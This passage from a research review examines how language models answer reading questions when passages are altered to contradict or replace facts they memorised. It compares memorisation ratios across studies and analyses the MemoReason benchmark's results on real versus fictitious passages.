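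None of these methods is reliable on a very small test. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with 3 to 100 questions, where they knew the true accuracy. Standard intervals and those from ordinary resampling were too narrow. When questions came in groups, intervals with Miller's correction were also too narrow, and only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups was accurate at every test size. The interval above of 0 to 25 points, which came from 20 passages, is therefore probably still too narrow.

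Making more altered versions of the same passage doesn't help much either, because the number of separate passages stays the same. In one of Miller's examples, an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference requires about 970 independent questions. Testers would usually need more if their questions share passages.

### Does recall account for the whole gap?

If a model loses accuracy after an edit because it is recalling the original answers, those answers should appear among its mistakes. The following check, which I derived for this report, makes this precise.

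Let *a* be accuracy on the original passages, *b* accuracy on the altered ones, and *o* the share of original answers on the altered ones. Suppose the model recalls its answer with probability *m*, ignoring the passage, and otherwise reads the passage and answers correctly with probability *r*. On an original passage, both routes can lead to the correct answer. On an altered passage, recall always produces the original answer, which is now wrong. So:

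- *a* = *m* + (1 − *m*)*r*
- *b* = (1 − *m*)*r*
- *o* = *m*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *a* − *b* = *m*, so the paired gap, *a* − *b*, equals the share of original answers, *o*. For example, if *m* is 0.1 and *r* is 0.8, then *a* is 0.82, *b* is 0.72, and both the gap and *o* are 0.10.

The model might instead read first and fall back on memory only when reading fails. Let *k* be the probability that memory then supplies the original answer:

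- *a* = *r* + (1 − *r*)*k*
- *b* = *r*
- *o* = (1 − *r*)*k*

Again, *a* − *b* = *o*. With *r* at 0.72 and *k* at about 0.36, the three results are still 0.82, 0.72 and 0.10, so the check can't distinguish the two processes. In the first, memory overrides good reading, and the model would have scored 80% on the altered passages without memory. In the second, memory doesn't lower the score, because the model answers from memory only when it would have been wrong anyway.

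In both cases *o* + *b* = *a*, so the memorisation ratio is *o*/*a*, the share of the model's correct answers on the original passages that came from memory. Here it is 0.10/0.82, or about 12%.

Psychologists have used similar reasoning about human memory. *Attention, memory and consciousness* reviews the process dissociation procedure, which Larry Jacoby introduced in 1991 to separate conscious recollection from familiarity. The two lead to the same response in one condition and to opposite responses in the other. Jacoby estimated recollection from the difference between the conditions, assuming that the two processes were independent. An altered-passage test has an advantage over this procedure because the original answers provide a second estimate of recall to compare with the difference.

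The check depends on three assumptions:

**The memorised answer is correct for the original passage.** If the model sometimes recalls a wrong answer, that answer will usually be wrong for both versions. The gap still equals *o*, but *o* then understates how often the model relies on memory.

The gap measures recall alone only if the edit leaves reading accuracy unchanged. Suppose *m* is still 0.1, but *r* falls from 0.8 to 0.7 because the altered passage is awkward. Then *b* is 0.63 and the gap is 0.19, but *o* remains 0.10, so recall explains only about half of the gap.

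One assumption is that misreadings do not produce the original answer by chance. In a four-option multiple-choice test, a model that misreads the altered passage and guesses among the three wrong options will pick the original answer a third of the time. With the same *m* and *r* as before, *o* rises to 0.16 while the gap stays at 0.10.

The gap can equal *o* even when the model isn't recalling anything. Suppose a model has no memory of the passage but overlooks a tenth of the edits. It will answer those questions as if the passage were unedited, so each correct answer it loses becomes an original answer, and the gap equals *o*. The systems that overlooked "almost" in Schlegel and colleagues' football reports did this. The tester therefore still needs to make the same edit in an invented passage as a control.

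The check also needs every question, including those the model got wrong on the original passage. If the tester keeps only the questions first answered correctly, *a* is 100%, and the gap exceeds *o* by exactly the share of other answers. In the earlier example, with 12 original, 68 edited and 20 other answers, the gap would be 32 points and *o* would be 12. Some of those 20 other answers may simply come from questions the model first got right by luck.

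With the full set of questions, the tester can calculate *a* − *b* − *o* and find its confidence interval by resampling whole passages. If the result is clearly above zero, direct recall can't explain the whole gap under these assumptions. The rest may arise because the altered passages are harder to read, or because familiar names and facts help the model read the originals without supplying the answers. Tighidet and colleagues' results seem to fit this pattern, since the models lost accuracy on the fictitious passages but rarely gave the original answers.

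## How often do models give the remembered answer after the passage changes?

Published rates range from almost zero to more than 90%, and much of that spread comes from how researchers set up their tests. The earliest systems often gave the original answer because of how researchers had trained them. In recent models, the rate depends more on how believable the altered passage is and on the instructions in the prompt.

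### Early question-answering systems

In 2021, Longpre and colleagues tested T5, a model that writes its own answer and so can give one that isn't in the passage, and RoBERTa, which can only pick out a stretch of the passage. They trained T5 on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, or on NewsQA, which has questions about news articles. During training, a search program found one passage for each question, which didn't always contain the answer. In the test, T5 always got the right passage, but with the answer replaced.

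They had four rules for choosing the replacement. One passage names Saint Peter as the guardian of the gates of heaven, and the question is whom you meet there:

| Rule | Replacement | Example | Fluent | Expected answer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | Another name for the same thing | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
| Corpus | An answer of the same type from the same dataset | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
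| Popularity | Something of the same type with a chosen level of Wikipedia traffic | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
| Type swap | An answer of a different type | The United Nations | 16% | Not measured |
| No change | None | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |

The last two columns come from the researchers' own ratings of 80 to 100 passages per rule. The researchers found the expected answer in 91% of the unaltered passages but only 82% of those altered by the corpus rule. Some altered passages therefore confused even people, and a system with no memory would also have missed some of the answers.

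With the corpus rule, the T5 model trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the edited answer in more than half of cases. It gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and the model trained on NewsQA gave it up to 75% of the time.

Many of these original answers probably came from the questions T5 had trained on. The Natural Questions model's memorisation ratio was 29.5% on the training questions, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in the training set, and only 1.5% on new questions with new answers. The last group may also have been about less familiar things, but the pattern looks more like contamination with the test's answers than like a chatbot's memory of a well-known passage.

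Larger models gave the original answer more often. On both the training questions and new questions with familiar answers, the ratio rose from under 15% for the T5 version with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for the version with 11 billion. Worse search results during training also raised the ratio, since passages that often lack the answer can teach a model to answer without them.

RoBERTa's ratio was close to zero, which is unsurprising because it picks its answers from the passage and the original answer was no longer there. Still, at least 15% of its responses were other answers, even though it had answered those questions correctly before the edit.

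On questions close to the training data, T5 gave the edited answer more often when the new name was famous. When a name replaced a number or date, T5 kept the original answer at least 83% of the time. That may be a sensible response to a passage that gives a person's name where a date should be.

Longpre and colleagues also read 40 of the "other" answers for each rule except popularity. After type swaps, 65% of these answers were invented and appeared nowhere in the passage. After alias swaps, 40% were the original answer in different words, so the strict scoring made T5 look less stable than it was.

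Adding altered passages to T5's training data almost removed the effect, cutting the model's ratio on the training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. Its accuracy on unaltered passages rose from 32.9% to 40.0% for new questions with new answers but fell from 70.9% to 64.9% on the training questions. The high ratios therefore came largely from how these systems had been trained.

### Why later studies found fewer original answers

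Chen and colleagues found much lower ratios in 2022 with Fusion-in-Decoder, the multi-passage system described earlier, which uses T5 to read up to 100 passages at once. These are the memorisation ratios on Natural Questions and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions:

| Passages per question in training | Passages per question in the test | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 14.1% | 34.8% |
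| 100 | 1 | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| 100 | 100 | 3.6% | 8.5% |

The middle row suggests that training made most of the difference. A system trained on 100 passages seldom gave the original answer, even when it had only one passage to read. On Natural Questions, the search program's top passage contained the answer 48.5% of the time, and at least one of the top 100 contained it 88.7% of the time, so a system trained on 100 passages could usually find the answer by reading. This fits Longpre and colleagues' finding about search quality.

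General-purpose language models don't go through this kind of training, so their behaviour needs a different explanation. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, tested eight of them, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They first asked each model a question without a passage and had it write down what it knew about the answer. They then contradicted that answer, either by swapping the name in the model's own text or by having ChatGPT write a new passage supporting a different answer. The models had to choose between the original answer, the edited answer and "uncertain".

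When names in a passage were swapped, the models often still gave the original answer, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. One altered sentence described London as the capital of the USA but still mentioned the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." When the passages were newly written, the models mostly gave the edited answer. When two such passages supported the edited answer, the memorisation ratio was between 1.7% and 15.8% on PopQA, a set of short factual questions about people, places and works.

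Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to coherence. The swapped text still contained details that fitted only the original answer, and a model could treat these as signs of a mistake. However, the new passages were also more persuasive. One named the Mauritanian town of Néma as the capital of France and cited the French government's website as proof. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of coherence from that of the extra claims.

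When Xie and colleagues gave the models one passage for each answer, the ratio on PopQA was between 43% and 65%. A model with no bias would be near 50% on an even split, although they describe these results as a strong confirmation bias. Their results with uneven splits are better evidence of bias, because GPT-4's ratio was still 50.3% when two of the three passages supported the edited answer.

A clue left over from the original passage may have a similar effect, because the model is then reading evidence on both sides.

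### Instructions and earlier answers

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that studies disagree because they test three different situations:

- **The model sees only a contradicting text.** The quality of the text should matter most.
- **The model's own answer is also in the conversation.** The result should depend mainly on how well the model knows the fact.
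- **The prompt says which source to use.** This instruction should matter more than anything else.

The test used 450 PopQA questions and contradicted each answer in a single sentence, for example by naming the wrong director for a film. For the situation with an earlier answer, the model first answered the question and then saw the sentence in the next message. A further test with 100 questions told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model followed the false sentence:

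| Model | Sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

Some of the remaining answers matched neither the original answer nor the altered one. DeepSeek gave such answers 25.5% of the time after giving its own answer, so it kept the original answer in only about 21% of cases. The figures in the last column appear to leave these answers out. When the models were told to use their own knowledge, the memorisation ratio calculated this way was about 94% for GPT-5.5 and 29% for DeepSeek. When told to use only the document, all five models did so every time.

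Without any document, the models answered only 40 to 62% of the questions correctly, so in many cases they had no correct memory to override. This doesn't explain the high rates in the first column, though, because Claude and GPT-5.5 each followed the false sentence 98.7% of the time even for the best-known third of subjects. The subject's fame made more difference once the model had given its own answer. Claude then followed the false sentence 95.3% of the time for the least-known third and 71.7% for the best-known third.

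Jeripity Venkata's experiments support the framework's predictions about instructions and earlier answers, but they didn't vary the quality of the text. For the effect of text quality, Jeripity Venkata relies on a comparison between Longpre and colleagues and Xie and colleagues, and gets one of the figures wrong. The paper says Longpre and colleagues' models ignored the document about 47% of the time. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of that work, the models gave the edited answer 47% of the time and the original answer 17% of the time.

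Jeripity Venkata also attributes Chen and colleagues' low ratios to the large number of passages that agreed with each other. That can't be the main reason on Natural Questions, where the system trained on 100 passages had a ratio of only 1.5% when it read a single passage.

### How believable the altered passage is

In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They used multiple-choice questions about psychology, economics and health, and kept only those that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time when given no document. They then had a language model write a document supporting a plausible wrong option.

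The models chose the document's answer in most cases, even for facts they clearly knew. They kept the original answer most often on FaithEval, an older test whose passages make obviously false claims. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept it more often than the other three models. The models pointed out the conflict in only about a third of responses, and they were much more likely to keep the original answer when they did.

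Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, varied how plausible the passage was and what the model had to do with it. They tested GPT-5.2 and five smaller open models from the Mistral, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families. In one example, a model's remembered answer is that debris from an asteroid impact carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. The altered passage attributes the grooves either to the gravity of Mars, which is plausible, or to a dance party, which is not.

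Some tasks required the model to answer only from memory. The correct response was the model's own earlier answer, so accuracy on these tasks is how often the model repeated that answer. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory, 71.8% when the passage was implausible, and 33.7% when the passage was plausible but contradicted its memory.

Accuracy also fell when the task was to answer only from the passage and the passage conflicted with the model's memory. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one that agreed with its memory. This drop doesn't measure how often it gave the remembered answer, because some of its mistakes could have been other wrong options. The conflict hardly affected tasks that only required copying a sentence from the passage.

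GPT-5.2's 33.7% seems to conflict with Jeripity Venkata's finding that GPT-5.5 seldom followed the false sentence when told to use its own knowledge. However, both the models and the tests differ. Jeripity Venkata used one bare sentence and warned the model about errors, while Sun and colleagues used whole passages and took their questions from datasets in which more than one answer is defensible. A model should be more likely to change its answer when the alternative has real support.

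Sun and colleagues also found that conflicts between a passage and the facts can affect scoring. They compared GPT-4o's marks for free-text answers with those of human annotators. GPT-4o agreed with the annotators less than they agreed with each other, partly because it marked as wrong some answers that fitted the passage but not the facts. A tester who uses a language model to score answers about altered passages could therefore undercount answers that match the edited text.

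### Wording, added text and the type of model

How often models give the remembered answer varies most with small changes to the prompt. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated a 2023 experiment by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick on 31 open models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral 3 families. Each prompt made a false claim, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked about it. On average, the models gave the remembered answer 30% of the time for capitals and 24% across six kinds of fact.

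The average rate of original answers for each kind of fact ranged from 7% for company founders and headquarters to 58% for official languages. Some rates were low because the models didn't know the facts. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models couldn't name the author of any book in the test even without a false statement, so they had no original answer to give. Larger models generally gave more original answers, as Longpre and colleagues had found with T5.

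The wording of the question could outweigh all of these factors. With the standard question, the post-trained version of Qwen3-14B preferred the original answer 0% of the time. When the prompt instead continued with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", or the same words for another country, the rate rose to 95%. Perhaps "of course" makes the next words read like a correction of the false statement. The prompts were plain text for the model to continue, without chat formatting, so the size of the effect may differ in a chat.

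Fouilhé and colleagues also replaced the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on the same claim. The rate of edited answers rose in all 31 models, by a median of 19 percentage points. This is more direct evidence that coherence matters than a comparison between separate studies. Some of the effect may come from repetition, though, because just stating the false fact twice raised the rate to between 85 and 97% in the Pythia models.

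Adding unrelated text had no consistent effect. When the researchers put 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question, Pythia-2.8B's rate of edited answers rose from 29% to 93%. The same text lowered the rate by 38.8 percentage points in one of the Ministral 3 models.

Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, compared Pythia and Mamba models. Pythia uses attention, which lets a model draw directly on any earlier word in the text. Mamba is a state-space model, which carries forward a running summary of what it has read. The two families were trained on the same data, and the researchers compared models of similar size. They placed one false statement among true ones about other things, in texts of 9 or 31 lines, and asked about 111 well-known facts.

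In the longer texts, the Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters gave the original answer at most 4.2% of the time. Mamba models of similar size gave it between 20 and 68% of the time. The gap remained when the researchers counted only facts that both models had memorised. An inability to find facts in the text doesn't explain the Mamba results, at least for the models with 790 million and 2.8 billion parameters, which could nearly always find a fact they hadn't memorised.

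Text length mattered mainly for Mamba. The share of edited answers from its 2.8-billion-parameter model fell from 93.7% in the short texts to 76.3% in the long ones. Sadi and colleagues note that state-space models are generally worse at retrieving details from a text. Mamba may therefore have answered from memory more often because the false statement was harder to retrieve, not because it rejected the statement.

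The results for Pythia look very different in these two studies. Fouilhé and colleagues also placed the false statement among true statements about other capitals. When it was in the middle of about 512 tokens of such text, Pythia-1.4B preferred the edited answer 7.8% of the time. In Sadi and colleagues' 31-line texts, the same model gave the edited answer 96.4% of the time.

The gap of almost 90 points most likely arose because Sadi and colleagues began each prompt with two worked examples about invented facts and asked the model to answer only from the text. The studies also used different facts and scoring methods, but these seem unlikely to explain so large a gap. A rate of original answers is therefore hard to interpret without the exact prompt.

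### When the answer needs both the passage and memory

In most of these tests, the edited answer is a name or an option that the model can take straight from the text. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) studied questions that also require remembered knowledge. One example is which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To answer "Italy", a model has to set aside Paris's real location but still recall that the tower is in Paris.

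In one study, GPT-4o and GPT-5 (Thinking) answered yes-or-no questions about causes correctly at least 90% of the time when the premise agreed with their prior knowledge. When the premise contradicted it, accuracy fell to about 50%, the score expected from guessing. Training GPT-4o on 160 examples with worked explanations helped only slightly.

An accuracy of 50% on yes-or-no questions could come from guessing as well as from repeating the original answers, so the study doesn't give a rate of remembered answers. Some of the questions are also debatable. In one, the model is told that heavy rain makes deserts expand and is asked whether heavy rain helps cacti grow. The expected answer is yes, since deserts have cacti, but a careful reader could accept the premise and still think that too much rain harms cacti.

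Even so, these results differ greatly from Jeripity Venkata's, and differences in test design probably explain much of the gap. When a passage names a film's director, the model has to do little more than copy the name, whereas these questions require it to use some of its knowledge and set aside the rest. The altered "Silver Blaze" passage is closer to these questions, because the reader has to combine the barking with general knowledge about dogs. A model that nearly always gives the edited answer after a name swap could still do badly on such a passage.

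## Does familiarity help even when the model reads the passage?

A model may do better on a familiar subject even when it takes its answers from the passage. People who know the history of the Apollo programme can probably follow an article about it more easily, and with fewer mistakes, than one about a made-up space programme. The tests in the previous section could easily miss this advantage, because they mostly count how often a model gives the original answer. A better way to detect it is to compare scores on a familiar passage with scores on a fictitious one that has the same structure but invented names, numbers and dates.

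Tighidet and colleagues built MemoReason, released in September 2026, to make this comparison. All nine models they tested lost accuracy on the fictitious passages. On reasoning questions whose answers had changed, recall of the original answers can account for less than half of the loss in each model.

### How MemoReason works

MemoReason has 100 passages, each with 12 questions. Most of the passages are introductions to Wikipedia articles on well-known subjects such as companies, natural disasters and space missions. Tighidet and colleagues turned each passage into a template by marking the names, numbers and dates that could change, then filled it in ten times with invented details. This gave them 1,200 questions about real passages and 12,000 about fictitious ones.

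Random replacements would often produce nonsense, so each template has rules. If a passage reports fourteen casualties, of whom nine were injured and five died, the new numbers also have to add up. Dates stay in the same order, and numbers stay within a plausible range of the original, so a person's age can't become 800. The name of a made-up country has to match the word for its people.

A description like "the greatest sprinter" could also identify a real person after the name was changed, so the annotators made such phrases vaguer unless the passage depended on them.

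Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the templates, rules, questions and answers, and 15 people checked them. Almost half of the questions and answers needed human correction. The work took about 200 hours, or two hours per passage. One audit still found 15 subtly faulty questions, about 1.4% of the set at the time, which the team corrected before release. So many corrections suggest that altered passages written and checked only by a model may contain many errors.

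There are four types of question. Extractive questions ask for something the passage states, while arithmetic, temporal and inference questions require some reasoning. Each passage has three questions of each type, one for each kind of answer. The examples here are constructed and imagine an article about a space programme:

| Kind of answer | Effect of the replacements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Variant | The correct answer changes | How many years passed between the two launches? |
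| Invariant | The correct answer stays the same | Did the crewed or the uncrewed launch come first? |
| Refusal | Neither version contains the answer | How much did the launch pad cost? |

The models were prompted to use only the document, answer briefly without explaining, and say so if the document didn't answer the question.

### Scores on real and fictitious passages

The middle columns of this table cover all the questions. The last column covers only variant questions that require reasoning.

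| Model | Real passages | Fictitious passages | Drop on variant reasoning questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 7.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | 8.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8% | 88.8% | 6.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.8% | 87.7% | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.1% | 86.3% | 6.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 78.3% | 76.9% | 6.6 |
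| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | 8.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 69.3% | 66.4% | 7.8 |

The drop on variant reasoning questions was similar in all nine models, and none of the 95% confidence intervals included zero. Claude's error rate on these questions rose from about 3% to about 11%. Its overall score fell by only 3.4 points because two-thirds of the questions have invariant or refusal answers, and it lost much less on those.

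Tighidet and colleagues report drops of "up to 15.7%" in their abstract. That figure is for the weakest model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, on variant inference questions alone. Inference questions had the largest drop of the three reasoning types in eight of the nine models. The researchers suggest this is because arithmetic and temporal questions follow patterns that are easier to learn in training, while inference questions are more varied.

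But accuracy also fell on variant extractive questions, where the model only has to find a stated answer, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation. GPT-OSS-120B lost 7.8 points on these, almost as much as on the reasoning questions. Claude lost 3.1 points, which is within the margin of error.

Invariant questions are useful because recalling the original answer can't make a model wrong. If accuracy falls on them, the model has probably lost some help it got from the real passage, or has more trouble reading the fictitious one. The change on invariant reasoning questions ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5, and only three models had a clear loss. Claude's loss was 1.7 points, again within the margin of error. The drops were larger on variant questions, but the two groups contain different questions, and a direct count of the original answers doesn't support the explanation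 that models were recalling them.

The results on refusal questions were mixed. Tighidet and colleagues see a hint that models are more willing to answer without evidence when the subject is familiar. That would make them refuse correctly more often on fictitious passages, but on the reasoning questions only four models did, and five refused correctly less often.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest scores in the study, dates from February 2026. No published test of this kind seems to cover the stronger models released since then, so it isn't known whether the gap has narrowed.

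### Names, numbers and the amount of reasoning

To find out which replacements mattered, Tighidet and colleagues changed only the names or only the numbers and dates. They tested three models on the 400 invariant questions, so the correct answers were the same in every version:

| Model | Real passages | Only numbers and dates changed | Only names changed | Everything changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
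| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 58.25% | 57.65% | 54.47% | 53.65% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 74.50% | 73.75% | 73.17% | 71.70% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 86.50% | 82.05% | 84.77% | 82.55% |

Changing the names clearly lowered OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score, while changing the numbers and dates clearly lowered Qwen's. Neither change had a clear effect on OLMo-3-7B-Think. So a simple explanation, such as models having trouble keeping track of strange names, doesn't fit all three.

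The researchers also replaced between 10% and 90% of the details at random. Partly altered passages can contradict what a model knows, because some of the real names remain. Claude's accuracy was 91.88% when 80% of the details were replaced and 92.30% when all of them were. Six of the seven models tested scored 0.42 to 0.87 points higher with full replacement than at their lowest. Contradictions may therefore reduce accuracy slightly, but differences this small could be due to chance, and the partly altered passages also had some extra scoring rules.

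More reasoning before answering didn't remove the gap. GPT-OSS-20B has three settings for reasoning effort, and the gap across all questions was 3.1 points on low and about 4.4 on both medium and high. The differences between these gaps were within the margin of error. Accuracy was highest on medium for both real and fictitious passages.

OLMo-3-7B-Think, which reasons at length before answering, scored 15.0 points higher than OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on reasoning questions about real passages and 12.6 points higher on those about fictitious ones. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that reasoning improved its accuracy but not its robustness. However, its larger gap between real and fictitious passages comes from the refusal questions, on which it scored 5.5 points lower with fictitious passages while OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 4.2 points higher. The two models' scores dropped by nearly the same amount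 on variant questions, and OLMo-3-7B-Think's dropped less on invariant ones.

If familiarity comes from repeated exposure, passages whose names occur often in the training data should show larger drops. The researchers counted these occurrences for OLMo-3-7B-Think and found no clear link. The correlation between a passage's average count and its drop was −0.10, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to 0.03. The count is a crude measure, since a name can occur many times without the model learning the facts in a particular passage. Almost all the passages were also about well-known subjects, which would make any link harder to detect.

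### How many of the mistakes were remembered answers?

Tighidet and colleagues tested the hypothesis that models skip the reasoning and give an answer they remember, which they call the Strong Parametric Shortcut Hypothesis. They took the models' mistakes on fictitious variant questions and checked whether each one matched the original answer. The resulting *Shortcut Rate* ranged from 1.0% to 3.2% on reasoning questions.

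This is an average over questions, not the share of all mistakes in which the model gave the original answer. For each question, the researchers calculate the share of failed versions for which the model gave the original answer, then average these shares over all the questions. If a model gets two of a question's ten versions wrong and gives the original answer to one of them, that question's share is 50%. A question with no failures counts as 0%, so an accurate model has many zeros, which pull its average down.

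An appendix describes this method for a follow-up test, and the main figures fit it too. Claude made only 41 mistakes on extractive questions, so even one original answer would be 2.4% of them. Its rate of 1.0% therefore can't be a share of the mistakes. GPT-OSS-20B's rates were 1.6% for arithmetic, 3.9% for temporal and 0.9% for inference questions. Weighting these by the number of mistakes gives about 1.8%, while a plain average gives about 2.1%, much closer to the reported 2.2%.

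The Shortcut Rate is still informative because it sets an upper limit on the share of altered items for which a model gave the original answer. Let *f* be the number of failed versions of a question and *m* the number of those where the model gave the original answer. The Shortcut Rate is the average of *m*/*f* over the questions, while the share of all altered items is the average of *m*/10, since every question has ten versions. As *f* is never more than 10, *m*/10 is never larger than *m*/*f*.

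For Claude, the limit is 2.0% of the 3,000 altered variant reasoning items, or about 60 original answers. If direct recall explained the whole gap, the share of original answers should equal the gap, as in the check described earlier. Claude's gap is 7.8 points, so recall can account for at most about a quarter of it. The limit is highest for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at 3.2%, which is just under half of its 6.6-point gap. For each of the other models, the limit is less than 40% of the gap.

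Tighidet and colleagues also conclude that models rarely make a mistake by repeating the original answer. Their figures don't establish this for Claude, which made 325 mistakes on these items. Original answers could make up between about 2% and 18% of those mistakes, depending on how they were spread across the questions. A count of original answers for each model would show the actual share.

The models may also have given few original answers because the fictitious passages contained nothing to trigger recall of the real ones. The follow-up test addressed this by keeping the real names and changing only the numbers and dates. The Shortcut Rates of the four models tested were still low, between 1.95% and 3.22%. However, questions whose answer is a name can only lower the rate, because this edit leaves the answer unchanged and giving it isn't a mistake.

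Keeping the real names doesn't seem to have helped much either. Claude made 307 mistakes on variant reasoning questions in this test, compared with 325 when everything changed. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B made more mistakes with the real names (825) than without them (745). If both tests had the same number of items, as seems likely, familiar names alone weren't enough to protect these models from mistakes. Perhaps they did better on the real passages partly because they also knew the numbers and dates.

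### Other comparisons of real and invented passages

An earlier benchmark shows why it matters that MemoReason uses the same questions for both versions. *CofCA* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4 rewrite 300 Wikipedia passages with new names and other details, and write new questions about them that each required combining two, three or four facts. For comparison, it used questions about real passages from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, three existing tests.

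GPT-4 got 69.9% of the HotpotQA questions exactly right but only 53.1% of the two-fact questions about rewritten passages. Wu and colleagues suggest that memory had inflated the scores on real passages. But GPT-4 scored 59.7% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 57.3% on MuSiQue, which also use real passages. Its scores on real passages therefore varied by up to 12.6 points, three-quarters of the 16.8-point gap between HotpotQA and the rewritten passages. Tighidet and colleagues are right that differences between the questions alone could explain the gap.

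CofCA also includes a closer comparison, based on another 300 passages from HotpotQA. GPT-4 scored 71.35% with the original passages, 65.62% after key words were replaced, and 63.49% after the passages were also translated into Chinese and back. The total drop of 7.9 points was less than half the gap in the main comparison. About 2 points of it came from the translation, which was meant to change only the wording. The questions may still have differed between versions, because the usual procedure was to write new ones for each rewritten passage.

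Gu and colleagues, whose invented world turns Geoffrey Hinton into Caleb Ardent, used matching questions about real and invented names from the start. One question asks who gave their name to the city where Ryan Reynolds was born (George Vancouver), and its counterpart asks the same about the invented Derek Veylan. They define the *knowledge advantage gap* as the score with real names minus the score with invented ones, and measure it with and without giving the model the documents.

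Without documents, a model should get almost none of the invented questions right, so the gap shows how much it can answer from memory alone. Access to the documents reduced the gap but didn't close it. This agrees with MemoReason, but here the models also had to find the right documents among thousands. Knowing that Reynolds was born in Vancouver could help a model find the right page as well as read it. MemoReason gives the model the passage, so differences in searching don't affect its results.

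### Passages that Wikipedia's editors changed

Wikipedia's editors constantly revise its articles, so researchers can find altered passages that nobody designed as a test. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, collected revisions of passages from six reading tests. Where the answer had to be a phrase from the passage, they kept only revisions that still contained that phrase. Most of the edits should therefore leave the answer unchanged.

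The researchers tested eight models, all small by today's standards, whose training data is public. They could therefore compare each revised passage with the Wikipedia text on the same subject that the model had seen in training. They scored how similar the two texts were in meaning, sorted the passages into ten groups by score, and calculated each model's accuracy in each group.

Accuracy generally fell as the passages became less similar to the training text. The most striking drop was OLMo-2-7B's on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 71.1% with the passages most similar to its training data to 12.5% with the least similar. People who answered a sample of questions from each group showed no consistent decline in accuracy, which is some evidence that the less similar passages weren't simply worse.

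However, losing the help of memory can't explain a score of 12.5% on yes-or-no questions, because guessing would give about 50%. The same model got 48.7% of the BoolQ questions right with no passage. The prompt also allowed the answer "unanswerable", and the model may have chosen it often when a passage looked unusual. Some passages were unusual because the researchers deliberately kept revisions by vandals. BoolQ was also the only test in which they kept questions that a model could answer without the passage.

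Wu and colleagues found a weaker effect on questions that require more reasoning. According to their fitted lines, going from no similarity to complete similarity would raise accuracy by about 24 points on HotpotQA and about 84 on SQuAD 2.0. In MemoReason, by contrast, inference questions usually showed the largest drops. The two studies may disagree because they measured different things. Wu and colleagues compared groups with different passages and questions, so their results have some of the same weakness as CofCA's. Passages that editors have changed heavily may differ from the rest in many ways besides familiarity.

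### Why use invented facts instead of contradicted ones?

Invented passages are a poor test of recall, but Basmov and colleagues prefer them for testing comprehension because they don't contradict what a model learned in training. Such a contradiction may lead even a model that reads well to give a wrong answer.

The 50 simple items described earlier each had a true and a contradicted version. A third version of each was about invented people or things. In the Wollstonecraft item, for example, a people called the Zogloxians fight for women's rights. The models did only slightly worse on the invented sentences than on the true ones. On the contradicted sentences, GPT-3.5 scored below 70 F1 with both of its prompts, and GPT-4 did so with one of its two.

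Basmov and colleagues read through the mistakes on plain statements and found that 93% were refusals to answer and 7% were answers from memory, such as "the euro" when the sentence said that Germany's currency was now the Deutsche Mark. A test that counted only answers from memory would have missed most of the effect of the conflict.

Familiarity can also make a model read worse. Basmov and colleagues changed the sentences so that they no longer answered the question, for example by saying that the Zogloxians "might have fought" for women's rights. The correct response was then that the text gave no answer. All the models often ignored words like "might" and "if", and did so most when the sentence contained a fact they had already learned. They seem to have been more likely to accept a phrase as the answer when it matched what they had learned.

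Most of the models did best on these uncertain sentences when the fact was false. They did so because a contradiction made them more likely to refuse in general, and refusing was correct here, not because they understood the word "might". A tester who used only contradicted facts would have overestimated how well the models understood uncertainty. The invented sentences avoided this problem.

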